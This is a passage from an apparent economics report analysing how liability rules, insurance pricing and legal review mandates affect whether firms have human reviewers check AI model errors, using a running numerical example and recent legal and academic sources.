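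Years of looking for rare things don't necessarily destroy attention, either. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so these cancers are slightly rarer than the 0.5% model's errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The jobs differ in training, time per image and how hard the targets are to see, so rarity can't explain the whole gap. The gap suggests that d depends at least as much on how an employer organizes the work as on how rare errors are.

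Professionals also have more to lose than participants in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients, some of whom were interviewed by a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers found no signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. The trial didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught.

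None of these experiments followed reviewers for months while a model's error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%. A one-hour experiment is too short to test this, because a reviewer who spends six minutes on each case would see only ten cases and would encounter an error from the 0.5% model in about one session in 20.

The firm in the running example could run the test itself by seeding errors into 0.5% of the cases for half of its 63 reviewers and 3.5% for the other half. With the model's own errors included, the two groups would see error rates of about 1% and 4%, the same fourfold difference as between the old and new models. In six months, each reviewer would check about 8,000 cases, and the groups would see about 1,250 and 8,800 seeded errors. Reviewing the extra cases would cost about $40,000. If reviewers didn't recognize the seeded errors, a fall in d from 60% to 30% would be unmistakable,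 and even a ten-point difference would probably show up.

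## How liability changes the decision to check

A firm's decision to check depends on how much of each loss it pays, as well as on how many errors its reviewers catch. Let s be the share that it pays. A review then saves the firm p × d × s × L, and its checking threshold becomes

threshold = c / (d × s × L)

If the firm in the running example pays half of each loss rather than all of it, the threshold for checking rises from 1.33% to 2.67%. The firm then doesn't check even the old model, which gets 2% of cases wrong. Each review of that model costs $4 and prevents $6 of harm, but the firm would bear only $3 of that harm. By dropping the reviews, the firm gains $1 per case and other people lose $3. Total harm rises from $4 million to $10 million a year. Checking the old model saves the firm money only if it bears at least two-thirds of each loss.

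Firms often bear less than the full loss from an error because some victims never notice it, can't prove what caused it, or have agreed to bear the risk. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the US bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

Employing reviewers can also raise the share of losses a firm pays. An article from Stanford HAI suggests that hospitals and clinicians may be more likely to face liability when an AI tool relies on a person, because the error may be connected to how the person and the software interact. Suppose the firm in the running example pays 75% of losses whether or not it has reviewers. With the old model, it pays $7.50 per case without them and $7 with them ($4 for the review and $3 in damages), so it checks. If having reviewers raised its share to 100%, checking would cost $8 per case and the firm would stop.

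### Strict liability, negligence and firms that can't pay

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If every victim claims in full, s is 100%, and the firm checks exactly when a check prevents more harm than it costs.

Under negligence, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents, which is also the test for the checking threshold. With the 2% model, a firm that skips reviews is negligent and owes $10 per case. The firm does better to review every case, because it then spends $4 per case and owes nothing for the errors its reviewers miss. Below an error rate of 1.33%, it can stop reviewing and still owe nothing.

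The firm therefore does the same checking under both rules, but it has different reasons to buy a better model. The table shows how much a firm with the 2% model would gain each year by switching to a better one.

| New error rate | Gain to the firm under strict liability | Gain to the firm under negligence | Yearly harm after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $1.2 million | $0 | $2.8 million |
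| 1.2% | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 0.5% | $5.5 million | $4 million | $2.5 million |

Under strict liability, the firm's gain equals society's. Under negligence, the firm gains only when it crosses the threshold and can dismiss its reviewers. It would pay up to $4 million a year for the 1.2% model, although that model is worth only $2 million a year to society and increases harm.

A court applying a negligence rule also needs evidence of care. It can usually find out whether somebody reviewed a case, but not how closely. If reviewers who should catch 60% of errors catch only 30%, the firm may still have a good defense. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) treats this problem as central when an AI system acts as a doctor. Making the AI side pay for its faults works well when the medical record can separate the AI's mistakes from the patient's failure to follow instructions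 and the natural course of the disease. When the record is too coarse for that, there may be no rule that works perfectly. Developers can also design the record that a court will later use to judge them.

Neither rule works properly on a firm that can't afford the damages. A firm with $5 million that could cause a $50 million loss has only $5 million to lose, so its checking threshold is ten times too high. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) cites a remedy from Hay and Spier's 2005 model of product liability, which is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. Insurance can also cover the gap, though it also affects the firm's incentives.

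### Why operators check only moderately good models

So far one firm has made every decision. With AI, the developer determines the error rate and the operator decides whether to check, so a court that makes one of them pay relieves the other. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model this choice. An expert, such as a doctor or an architect, has a safe option and a risky one:

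1. The developer privately decides how far to improve its model beyond a baseline that everyone knows, and sets a price.
2. The operator decides whether to buy the model, which then recommends one of the options.
3. The operator can pay c to check whether the recommendation is a hallucination. If it is, the check reveals this with probability d.
4. The operator chooses an option.

The safe option is worth 0. The risky option earns the operator V but does harm L to someone else in a share q of cases. When the model hallucinates, it recommends an option at random and is right half the time, so an error rate of 10% means it hallucinates in 20% of cases.

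Take V = 1, L = 4, q = 50%, d = 80% and c = 0.1, and suppose that the operator has to pay for any harm. Without the model, the risky option is worth 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the operator chooses the safe one. If the model recommends the risky option, the chance that it does harm is p. Following the recommendation without a check is worth

1 − 4p

A check costs 0.1. It also leads the operator to give up the risky option, and its gain of 1, whenever it reveals a hallucination, which happens with probability 1.6p. The harm that the check misses costs 0.8p on average. Following the recommendation after a check is therefore worth

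0.9 − 2.4p

| Error rate (p) | Worth if followed unchecked | Worth if checked first | Operator's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.60 | −0.06 | Ignore the model |
| 30% | −0.20 | 0.18 | Check |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 | Check |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.66 | Check |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.78 | Follow unchecked |
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.85 | Follow unchecked |

The operator checks only when the error rate is between 6.25% and 37.5%. De Chiara and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of cases without a hallucination, and on that scale the range is 0.25 to 0.875.

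The 6.25% limit is a version of the checking threshold, c / (d × (L − 2V)). The formula subtracts 2V because stopping a harmful action also gives up its profit, and because the check stops an equal number of recommendations that were right by luck. The 37.5% limit has no counterpart in the running example, where the firm uses its model for every case. Here, a very bad model gets no checks because nobody acts on its advice. As models improve from a poor start, checking first becomes worthwhile and later becomes unnecessary. People who see better models increase oversight and people who see them reduce it could therefore both be right, about models of different quality.

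When the operator is liable, it checks and acts exactly as society would want. If the developer is liable instead, the operator in this example never checks. It gains 1 each time it follows a recommendation to take the risky option and loses nothing if someone gets hurt. A check would cost 0.1 and could only make it give up a profitable action.

### Why the developer may need to be liable

A drawback of operator liability is that it removes the developer's reason to improve the model. Buyers know the model's baseline but can't see how much the developer has invested beyond it, so they pay the same price whether or not it has. A developer that doesn't pay for harm therefore gains nothing from extra accuracy and leaves the model at its baseline, as buyers expect.

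A liable developer has a reason to invest in accuracy. With the numbers above, each percentage point off the error rate saves it 0.04 in damages per unchecked recommendation. If the operator checks and catches 80% of hallucinations, the saving falls to 0.008. More skilled checkers can therefore lead the developer to choose a less accurate model, and De Chiara and colleagues show that this model may be less accurate than would be best for society.

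Which liability rule is better depends on whether checking or investment in reducing errors matters more. Suppose the developer could cut the error rate by a quarter at a cost of 0.02 per recommendation to take the risky option. If the error rate starts at 20%, operator liability is better because the operator checks, and each such recommendation is worth 0.42. Under developer liability, the error rate falls to 15% but nobody checks, so the recommendation is worth 0.38 after the cost of the improvement. If the error rate starts at 4%, nobody checks under either rule, and the recommendation is worth more under developer liability (0.86) than under operator liability (0.84).

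In this example, developer liability becomes the better rule once the error rate falls to about 13%, while checking is still worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues prove a similar result for their general model of risky activities. Operator liability can be better only in the range where it leads to checking, and developer liability becomes better before the model is good enough to go unchecked. The best rule can therefore change as the technology improves. A legislature that made operators liable to encourage checking would have to reconsider once the checks stopped being worth their cost.

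This conclusion holds only if buyers can't see how accurate each model is. If they could, they would pay more for a better one, and operator liability would produce the right amount of both investment and checking. Vendors wrongly advertised the legal research tools mentioned earlier as free of hallucinations, which suggests that buyers often can't judge accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues also assume a single developer and parties rich enough to pay all damages.

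The model mostly leaves out private agreements between developer and operator. De Chiara and colleagues note that some developers disclaim responsibility and tell users to verify the output. Microsoft, by contrast, has promised to protect paying customers who face copyright lawsuits over material its AI generates. In the model, such a promise could attract buyers and commit Microsoft to investing in accuracy.

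### When a better baseline ends useful checking

Operators may still check under developer liability if they care enough about their reputation. Suppose that each harmful outcome costs the victim 4 and the operator 3 in lost reputation, which the operator can't pass on to anyone. The total loss to society is 7, so checks are worth their cost at any error rate above 2.5%, as long as the model is good enough to use. But the operator considers only its own loss of 3, so it stops checking when the error rate falls below 12.5%.

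At an error rate of 13%, the operator checks. A recommendation to take the risky option is worth 0.51 to everyone combined, and the expected harm to victims is about 0.10. If the baseline improves and the error rate falls to 12%, the operator stops checking. The recommendation is then worth 0.16, and the expected harm to victims rises to 0.48.

The developer has more reason to improve the model because nobody catches its mistakes, but it would have to bring the error rate down to 7% to make up the loss from dropping the checks. De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer's extra investment doesn't always make up this loss, so a better baseline can lower the developer and operator's combined profits. As in the running example at 1.2%, harm rises even though the model improves. But here the checks were still worth buying, and the operator dropped them because someone else was paying the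 damages.

One possible remedy is to make the operator liable if it doesn't check and the developer liable if it does. With the original numbers and no reputational cost, an operator that can prove both that it checked and what it found will check at any error rate above about 4.2%. Checking is efficient only above 6.25%, so between those two rates the operator will run checks that cost more than they save.

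The result is worse if the operator can prove that it checked but nobody can establish what it found. The operator then checks whenever the error rate is above 2.5%, and takes the risky option even when the check reveals a hallucination. Each check costs 0.1 and shifts liability to the developer, but prevents no harm. A court or regulator that rewards proof of review would consider the operator diligent.

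### Users who trust a model too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) starts from a different point because users in its model can respond to real changes in accuracy. If users judge accuracy correctly, the best rule makes them pay for all harm. They then put in the right amount of effort and pay more for a better model, so the manufacturer invests the right amount without being liable.

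The result changes when users think the AI is more accurate than it is. The user's effort in the model goes into a separate question from the AI's. For example, the AI might say whether a patient has cancer, while the doctor works out whether this patient would benefit from treatment. The doctor's effort can still prevent harm when the AI is wrong, because it may lead the doctor not to treat. The doctor adds effort until

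s × p̂ × u × L = cost of slightly more effort

Here p̂ is the doctor's estimate of the error rate, and u is the chance that the treatment wouldn't help a patient who has the disease. A doctor who believes the error rate is half its true level makes the same effort as one who knows the true rate but pays only half the damages. In the running example, a fully liable firm that made this mistake would stop checking once the true error rate fell below 2.67%, just like the firm with s = 50%.

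The manufacturer can also exploit the mistake. If users' estimates of accuracy rise faster than accuracy itself, they overpay for improvements and the manufacturer invests too much; it invests too little if their estimates rise more slowly. Obidzinski and Oytana find that moving some liability to the manufacturer then helps only under certain conditions, because it also gives users less reason to make an effort. In some cases users make more effort overall, because the manufacturer responds by making the AI less accurate.

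Overconfidence harms checking more when the model is better. If users put the error rate one percentage point too low, they overlook half the errors of a model that is wrong 2% of the time, and 80% of the errors of one that is wrong 1.25% of the time. But not all users trust AI too much. Obidzinski and Oytana cite research in which managers relied too heavily on AI advice, social workers showed no significant bias, and radiologists made too little use of AI predictions. It would be hard to justify splitting liability the same way for all three groups.

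In their 2024 paper, Obidzinski and Oytana add that a more autonomous system can make its user less attentive. In their example, a person working without AI always has to act and does 10 units of harm on average. With a partly autonomous system, the person acts 60% of the time but does 20 units of harm each time, so average harm rises to 12. With a highly autonomous system, the person acts 20% of the time and does 30 units each time, so average harm falls to 6. They find that making the manufacturer pay for harm can lead it to make the system more autonomous, but it may then raise the price so much that some users don't buy the system.

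### Making both parties careful

If the operator and developer split each loss, neither takes all of it into account. A 50–50 split raises the operator's checking threshold to 2.67% and halves the developer's gain from improving the model. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) finds that making AI producers strictly liable, and users liable only when at fault, avoids this problem and leads both to take the right amount of care.

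The running example shows how such a combination can work. A firm that doesn't review the 2% model's output is at fault and owes $10 per case, so it spends $4 per case on review. Because the firm has been careful, the developer pays for the remaining $4 of harm. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point would save the developer $2 million a year, which is the improvement's full value to society when reviewers catch 60% of errors.

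Chopard and Musy also find that making the physician alone liable is efficient. An earlier version of the paper emphasizes that a legislature would need to know how the two sides share compensation and whether their precautions are complements or substitutes. In a separate model, of two competing producers of diagnostic AI, they find that how physicians and producers divide compensation doesn't affect the quality of the systems, although the size of the payment affects price competition.

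The fault-based half of the combination requires courts to judge how carefully the operator checked. Obidzinski and Oytana rule this out because they assume that nobody else can observe the operator's effort. This is probably the most important disagreement between the two pairs of economists. If courts can tell a careful review from a careless one, they can hold the operator to a standard and leave the remaining loss with the developer. Otherwise, the operator will check properly only if it pays for the errors it misses.

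Courts would also have to update the standard as models improve. If a court still required the firm in the running example to review every case after the error rate fell to 0.5%, the firm would pay for reviews that cost more than they save.

### European product liability

The European Union has adopted the developer's half of this combination. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products, and the new definition of a product includes software and AI systems. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

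Several changes raise the share of losses that developers pay. EUbusiness explains that under the new rules, a court can ease the burden of proof when a claimant faces excessive difficulty. The claimant then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. Januschewsky (2026) adds in *Neue Produkthaftung* that manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates while they control the software. The directive also ends a €500 deductible for property damage. Errors like those in the running example, which do $500 of harm each, would previously have fallen below it.

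The directive covers only damage to natural persons, so a company can't use it to recover its own losses. ActuIA points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money that the agent loses. If the errors in the running example were wrong payments or bad investment advice, the directive would not change s. Countries also have to write the rules into national law, and five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

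A firm that uses a purchased model to decide its own cases is usually an operator rather than a manufacturer, so its liability for failing to check depends mostly on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. De Chiara and colleagues describe it as introducing a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damage. Together, the two directives would have come close to the combination that Chopard and Musy consider efficient.

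Some politicians want the withdrawn law back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while a leading center-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. The proposals mostly concern the companies that build AI, including liability for harm during testing. An interview with the Socialist member Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also covers the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system. The part of the law that covers operators matters most for the decision to check.

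### Unchecked output in US courts and hospitals

US courts have had few chances to settle who pays when AI or other software injures someone. A 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief calls the case law on physical injuries sparse and analyzes 51 cases. The cases involve software for managing care, physicians' use of software in treatment decisions, and faulty software in medical devices.

One US rule already holds healthcare providers, as operators, responsible when they rely on an algorithm that is less accurate for some groups of patients and this contributes to a wrong clinical decision. *AI Bias Liability* models how a physician responds to liability when consulting the AI is optional. The physician may use it less overall, which avoids the liability without extra checking. Whether patients benefit depends on how good the physician's unaided decisions are.

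The clearest examples of people being fined over unchecked AI output come from court cases. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. The court fined two lawyers and their firm, according to Chambers, a publisher of guides to law firms. They were the operators of the tool, and they were fined because they hadn't checked its output. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wasn't fined.

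Looking up a citation is cheap and almost always reveals whether the case exists, so checking is worthwhile even when invented citations are rare. Suppose a check takes two minutes and costs $10 of a lawyer's time, while filing an invented case costs the lawyer $10,000 in fines, extra work and lost business. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one citation in a thousand is invented. Legal AI tools would have to improve a great deal before a lawyer could sensibly skip this check.

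A fine can also correct the incentives of an operator that doesn't bear the whole loss. If the firm in the running example paid only half of each $500 loss, a fine of $250 for each missed error would bring its checking threshold back to 1.33%.

Invented citations are also unusually easy for courts to punish, because the error shows that nobody looked up the case. A missed tumor is much weaker evidence that nobody checked, since a radiologist may have examined the scan carefully and still agreed with the AI.

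## How insurance changes the decision to check

A firm that is liable for its errors often buys insurance, and the insurer then pays most of the damages. The firm has less reason to check because a missed error costs it less, a problem economists call moral hazard.

The firm in the running example would have little reason to insure 20,000 predictable losses of $500 each. Suppose instead that one error in 1,000 leads to a $500,000 claim and the rest do no harm. The average loss per error is still $500, so the earlier thresholds apply. The firm would expect eight claims a year with the 2% model and its reviewers, costing $4 million. Insurance would protect it against an unlucky year with, say, 15 claims costing $7.5 million.

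In a 1972 study of how insurance affects other precautions, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which shrinks a loss, from self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. A limit on how much money a model can pay out at once is self-insurance, while a reviewer is self-protection. Loubergé and Dionne (2024) summarize the results in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*. Insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so a firm with more cover spends less on shrinking its losses. Insurance can discourage or encourage self-protection, depending on how much the premium falls when a loss becomes less likely.

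The blog Healthcare Economist explains why insurance can either encourage or discourage precautions. Insurance makes a loss less costly to the buyer, so the buyer gains less by preventing it. But if the insurer charges careful buyers less, taking precautions also lowers the premium. An insurer that can't observe precautions can't offer that discount, and in that case insurance usually discourages precautions.

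### Deductibles and premiums

A deductible is the part of each claim that the firm pays itself. Suppose it is $100,000 per claim, or an average of $100 per error, and the insurer pays the other $400. Let D be the average deductible per error, and let k be the share of the insurer's savings from checks that it returns to the firm through lower premiums. For a fully liable firm, the checking threshold becomes

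threshold = c / (d × (D + k × (L − D)))

| Insurance | What the firm saves per prevented error | Checking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | 1.33% |
| Flat premium, $100 deductible (k = 0) | $100 | 6.67% |
| Premium returns half the savings (k = 0.5) | $300 | 2.22% |
| Premium returns all the savings (k = 1) | $500 | 1.33% |

With a flat premium, the firm stops checking the 2% model, and harm rises from $4 million to $10 million a year.

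The firm loses money too. An insurer that expects no checks must charge at least $8 million a year to cover its share of the harm. Deductibles cost the firm another $2 million, for a total of $10 million. If the firm could prove that it checked every case, the premium could fall to $3.2 million and the deductibles to $800,000. Review would cost $4 million, for a total of $8 million, so proof of checking is worth up to $2 million a year to the firm.

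Even if the insurer passed on all its savings through a lower premium, the firm still wouldn't check the 0.5% model. Reviewing every case would cost $4 per case and save only $1.50, with $1.20 coming from the premium and 30 cents from deductibles.

### What an insurer can observe

An insurer can easily confirm that a firm employs 63 reviewers, but not that they review cases carefully. Suppose it gives any firm where a person approves every case the full discount for the 2% model, which is $4.80 per case. A real review costs $4 and saves the firm $6 in premiums and deductibles, for a net gain of $2. A glance that costs $1 and catches nothing still earns the discount, for a net gain of $3.80, so the firm gains more from glances than from real reviews.

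A firm of this size would have about 20 claims a year instead of eight, so its insurer would soon notice. A firm one-twentieth as large would have about one claim a year instead of one every two and a half years, and its insurer might need many years to notice. Claims become rarer as models improve, which makes this method of detection slower.

Seeding test errors would be quicker, though the insurer would have to control the test. Making and reviewing the 1,000 errors needed for a good estimate of the detection rate would cost about $14,000 a year. Proof of checking is worth $2 million, so an insurer could profitably offer the test to a large customer.

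### Insurers as private regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments because insurers collect and use information better. In a condensed version from the Cato Institute, they describe how insurers use detailed application forms, inspections, premiums that vary with the customer's care, and investigations of claims. Competition gives insurers a reason to use these tools, since an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and win customers.

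Ben-Shahar and Logue also see an advantage in insurance over legal mandates. A regulator must decide whether to require a precaution, whereas an insurer only has to price the reduction in risk. Each firm can then compare the discount with what the precaution would cost it. In the running example, a firm with the 2% model would accept a discount for real review, and a firm with the 0.5% model would sensibly decline it.

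Some of Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. They cite direct evidence that US insurers' long-standing practice of adjusting each employer's premiums to its claims made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms, where claims are also most informative.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reject what they call the "regulation thesis" and argue that insurers' efforts mostly limit the extra losses that insurance itself creates. The running example supports them, since even a perfect discount only returns the threshold to 1.33%, its level before the firm bought insurance. Trout (2025) reviews the dispute in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and lists the critics' examples of some insurers underpricing risks to gain market share and others encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information.

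Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance startup, argues that insurance can still reduce harm when firms have too little reason to be careful without it. For example, the firm from the last section has $5 million but could cause a $50 million loss. If it bought full cover at a premium that depended on its checks, it would take the whole loss into account.

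But that firm has little reason to buy full cover. If the chance of the loss is 1% a year, a fair premium is $500,000, while the firm's own expected loss is only $50,000. Trout therefore concludes that insurance would need a carefully designed mandate to reach its potential among the leading AI developers. Trout also sees much less potential in insuring small risks and accidents that harm a firm's own customers, because the market already gives firms some reason to prevent them.

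Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply the critics' case to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers, who used questionnaires that often didn't show how companies had set up their safeguards. Cyber insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and companies that invested in security often paid no less. Closer inspection might have helped, but insurers feared it would drive customers to competitors.

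Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have started to overcome these problems. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring some controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity, but this helps less with the decision to check. A premium of $8 per case would discourage the firm in the running example from doubling its volume, but it wouldn't give the firm any reason to review the cases it already has.

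Trout also notes that insurers can test live AI systems cheaply by trying to make them fail. Reviewers' attention is harder to test, so premiums may reflect the model's error rate but not the quality of review. That would push firms toward better models even when human review would cost less. With the $100 deductible, an insured firm that doesn't check would save $7.5 million a year by switching from the 2% model to the 0.5% model. The switch is worth only $5.5 million to society, because the alternative is to keep the old model and review its output.

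### A formula for pricing model errors

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) propose a way to price these risks in *Algorithmic Insurance*. They model an AI system that gives each case a score and flags those above a cut-off, such as mammograms that may show cancer. In their case study, the insurer charges

premium = 1.15 × expected payout + 0.06 × (bad-year payout − expected payout)

The bad-year payout is the average payout in the worst 5% of outcomes. If the expected payout is $1 million and the bad-year payout is $5 million, the premium is $1.39 million.

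The insurer also sets the cut-off as a condition of cover. It can check the setting through decision logs and audits, and refuse claims from decisions made at any other cut-off.

Their example of breast cancer screening shows why an insurer might care about the cut-off. In a service that screens 50,000 women a year, about 400 have cancer. The most accurate cut-off flags almost nobody and finds only about 1% of the cancers, but it is right more than 99% of the time because so few women are ill. The insurer's cut-off flags 15.9% of the scans and finds 67% of the cancers. The error rate (p in this report) rises from about 0.8% to 15.6%, but most of the added errors are false alarms, which cost far less than missed cancers. A discount for a low error rate would therefore reward the system that misses nearly all the cancers.

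Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki then add human oversight, assuming that a radiologist who reviews every scan halves both the losses and the premium. For the screening service, reviewing every scan would save about $670,000 a year in premiums but cost $1.75 million in fees. They find that the service should review 33% of its scans if it considers only the premium, and that a clinic that examines women with symptoms or abnormal results should review 46%.

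These percentages depend heavily on the assumed cost of partial review. In the model, reviewing a third of the scans costs less than 4% as much as reviewing them all, on the reasoning that radiologists can focus on uncertain cases. At the normal fee per scan, partial review would cost about $580,000 and save about $130,000 in premiums. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki report that partial review remains the best choice under almost all the alternatives they tried. But with a fixed fee per scan and their other assumptions unchanged, the premium savings wouldn't justify any review.

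If the service also counts the losses it bears itself, mostly follow-up tests after false alarms, it should instead review every scan. A service that based its decision on the insurance discount would therefore review far too few scans, even if the insurer priced its own risk correctly.

The insurer's premium also leaves out most of the losses patients suffer from missed cancers. At the insurer's cut-off, the system still misses about 131 cancers a year, but Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that only 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. The insurer therefore expects to pay for fewer than three of them and sets its premium on that basis.

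Model quality and human review are substitutes in this formula, because the discount for review is a percentage of the premium. If a better model cut the screening service's premium by three-quarters and nothing else changed, the best share of scans to review would fall from 33% to about 13%.

The proposal also assumes the insurer can observe and enforce the cut-off, which is plausible for a number in a configuration file. An insurer that wanted to give a discount for human review would still have to find out whether the radiologists were looking carefully.

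### Exclusions and new products in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes insurers' standard policy forms, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, as Insurance Journal explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to personal and advertising injury. That form makes no exception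 for output that a person has checked, so a firm loses the same cover however much of its output it reviews.

In August, Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force. The state-licensed market offered no insurance product to replace the lost cover. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

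With an exclusion, a firm that can afford the damages bears the whole loss again. In the running example, such a firm's threshold falls from 6.67% to 1.33%, and it resumes checking the 2% model. Exclusions could therefore lead solvent firms to check more. A firm that can't afford the damages still has too little reason to check, and its victims may get nothing.

Other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. A firm that saw a 50% chance of being covered would expect to pay $300 of each $500 loss, which puts its checking threshold at 2.22%. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,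 Marsh CEO Says*.

A smaller group of companies sells cover for AI errors or helps other insurers price it. According to Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, the German reinsurer Munich Re introduced the first major product in 2018. Trout names AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the startups now competing in this market. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC's founders argue that insurance can reward safer AI practices, as fire insurance once rewarded safer buildings.

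It is unclear whether these companies reward human review, better models or both. Trout describes risk-adjusted premiums as a tool insurers can use, but doesn't give any AI insurer's actual prices or application questions. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's discount for review is only a proposal.

Claims data are also scarce. Trout reports that AI-related losses have begun to reach insurers, but Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki had to base their loss estimates on medical malpractice because courts had no record of cases about algorithms. Schwarcz and Wolff add that companies don't have to report many kinds of AI incident, so insurers may never learn about them.

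An operator could find out how much its insurer values checking by asking for two quotes on the same model, one with every case reviewed and one with none. For the 2% model with a $100 deductible, a premium that fully reflected review would fall from $8 to $3.20 per case, before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the two quotes were the same, the insurer would give the operator no reason to keep its reviewers.

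## Legal requirements for human review

A government that doesn't trust liability or insurance to make firms check their models can require them to by law. The law usually covers things an inspector can confirm, such as whether a person approved each case. Firms then can't cut review spending below the legal minimum as models improve, but reviewers can still put less effort into each case.

In the running example, a $4 review of a case from the 2% model prevents only $1 of harm if the reviewer catches 10% of errors instead of 60%. The table shows the total cost per case, which is the price of the review plus the remaining harm.

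| Error rate (p) | No review | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10.00 | $8.00 | $13.00 |
| 0.5% | $2.50 | $5.00 | $6.25 |

Inattentive review of the 2% model leaves customers slightly better off than no review, but it raises the total cost by $3 per case. A required review lowers the total only if the error rate is above the checking threshold, which can be rewritten as

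d > c / (p × L)

For the model with a 2% error rate, reviewers have to catch more than 40% of errors to save more than they cost. Once the error rate is below 0.8%, even a reviewer who caught every error would cost more than they saved. A review requirement that suits today's model can therefore become wasteful when a better model arrives.

A review requirement is most useful when firms pay for only part of the harm they cause. Suppose the law makes a person approve every case, and firms can comply with the $1 glance from the last section, which catches nothing. Replacing the glance with a real review costs $3 more and prevents $6 of harm with the 2% model. A firm that pays 60% of each loss avoids $3.60 in losses, so it reviews properly, although it wouldn't have reviewed at all without the law. A firm that pays 40% avoids only $2.40, so it keeps using the glance.

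With the 2% model, firms that pay more than two-thirds of each loss would do real reviews even without the law. Under the law, firms that pay between half and two-thirds would also do real reviews, while firms that pay less than half would only glance. With the 0.5% model, a real review prevents only $1.50 of harm, so every firm would choose glances, which would cost $1 million a year and have no benefit.

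Laws differ in which part of the review they protect.

| Kind of rule | What the firm has to keep | What can still fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' competence and authority | Qualified people who can overrule the model | Number of reviewers, time per case, effort |
| Extra duties for decisions without meaningful human involvement | Either the reviewers or the extra duties | Effort, if the regulator can't tell |
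| Workload cap | Time available for each reviewed case | Share of cases reviewed, effort |
| Minimum crew | Headcount | Effort |

### Competence and authority in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates who oversees a high-risk system and what they can do. Article 14, as amended, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior, interpret its output, overrule it and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

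Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves operators free to organize their own resources. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 sets a general minimum for the number of reviews, the minutes per case or the share of errors that reviewers catch. Article 14 only requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A firm that moved from the 2% model to the 0.5% model might be able to defend replacing most of its 63 reviewers with a small team that watches for unusual results.

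The developer's instructions may limit that freedom, because they can include oversight measures that the operator has to follow. A developer that is liable for harm has a reason to ask for too much review. Telling operators to check every case from the 0.5% model would save the developer $1.50 per case in damages but cost the operator $4. Competition might restrain this, since operators would prefer a similar model whose instructions require less review.

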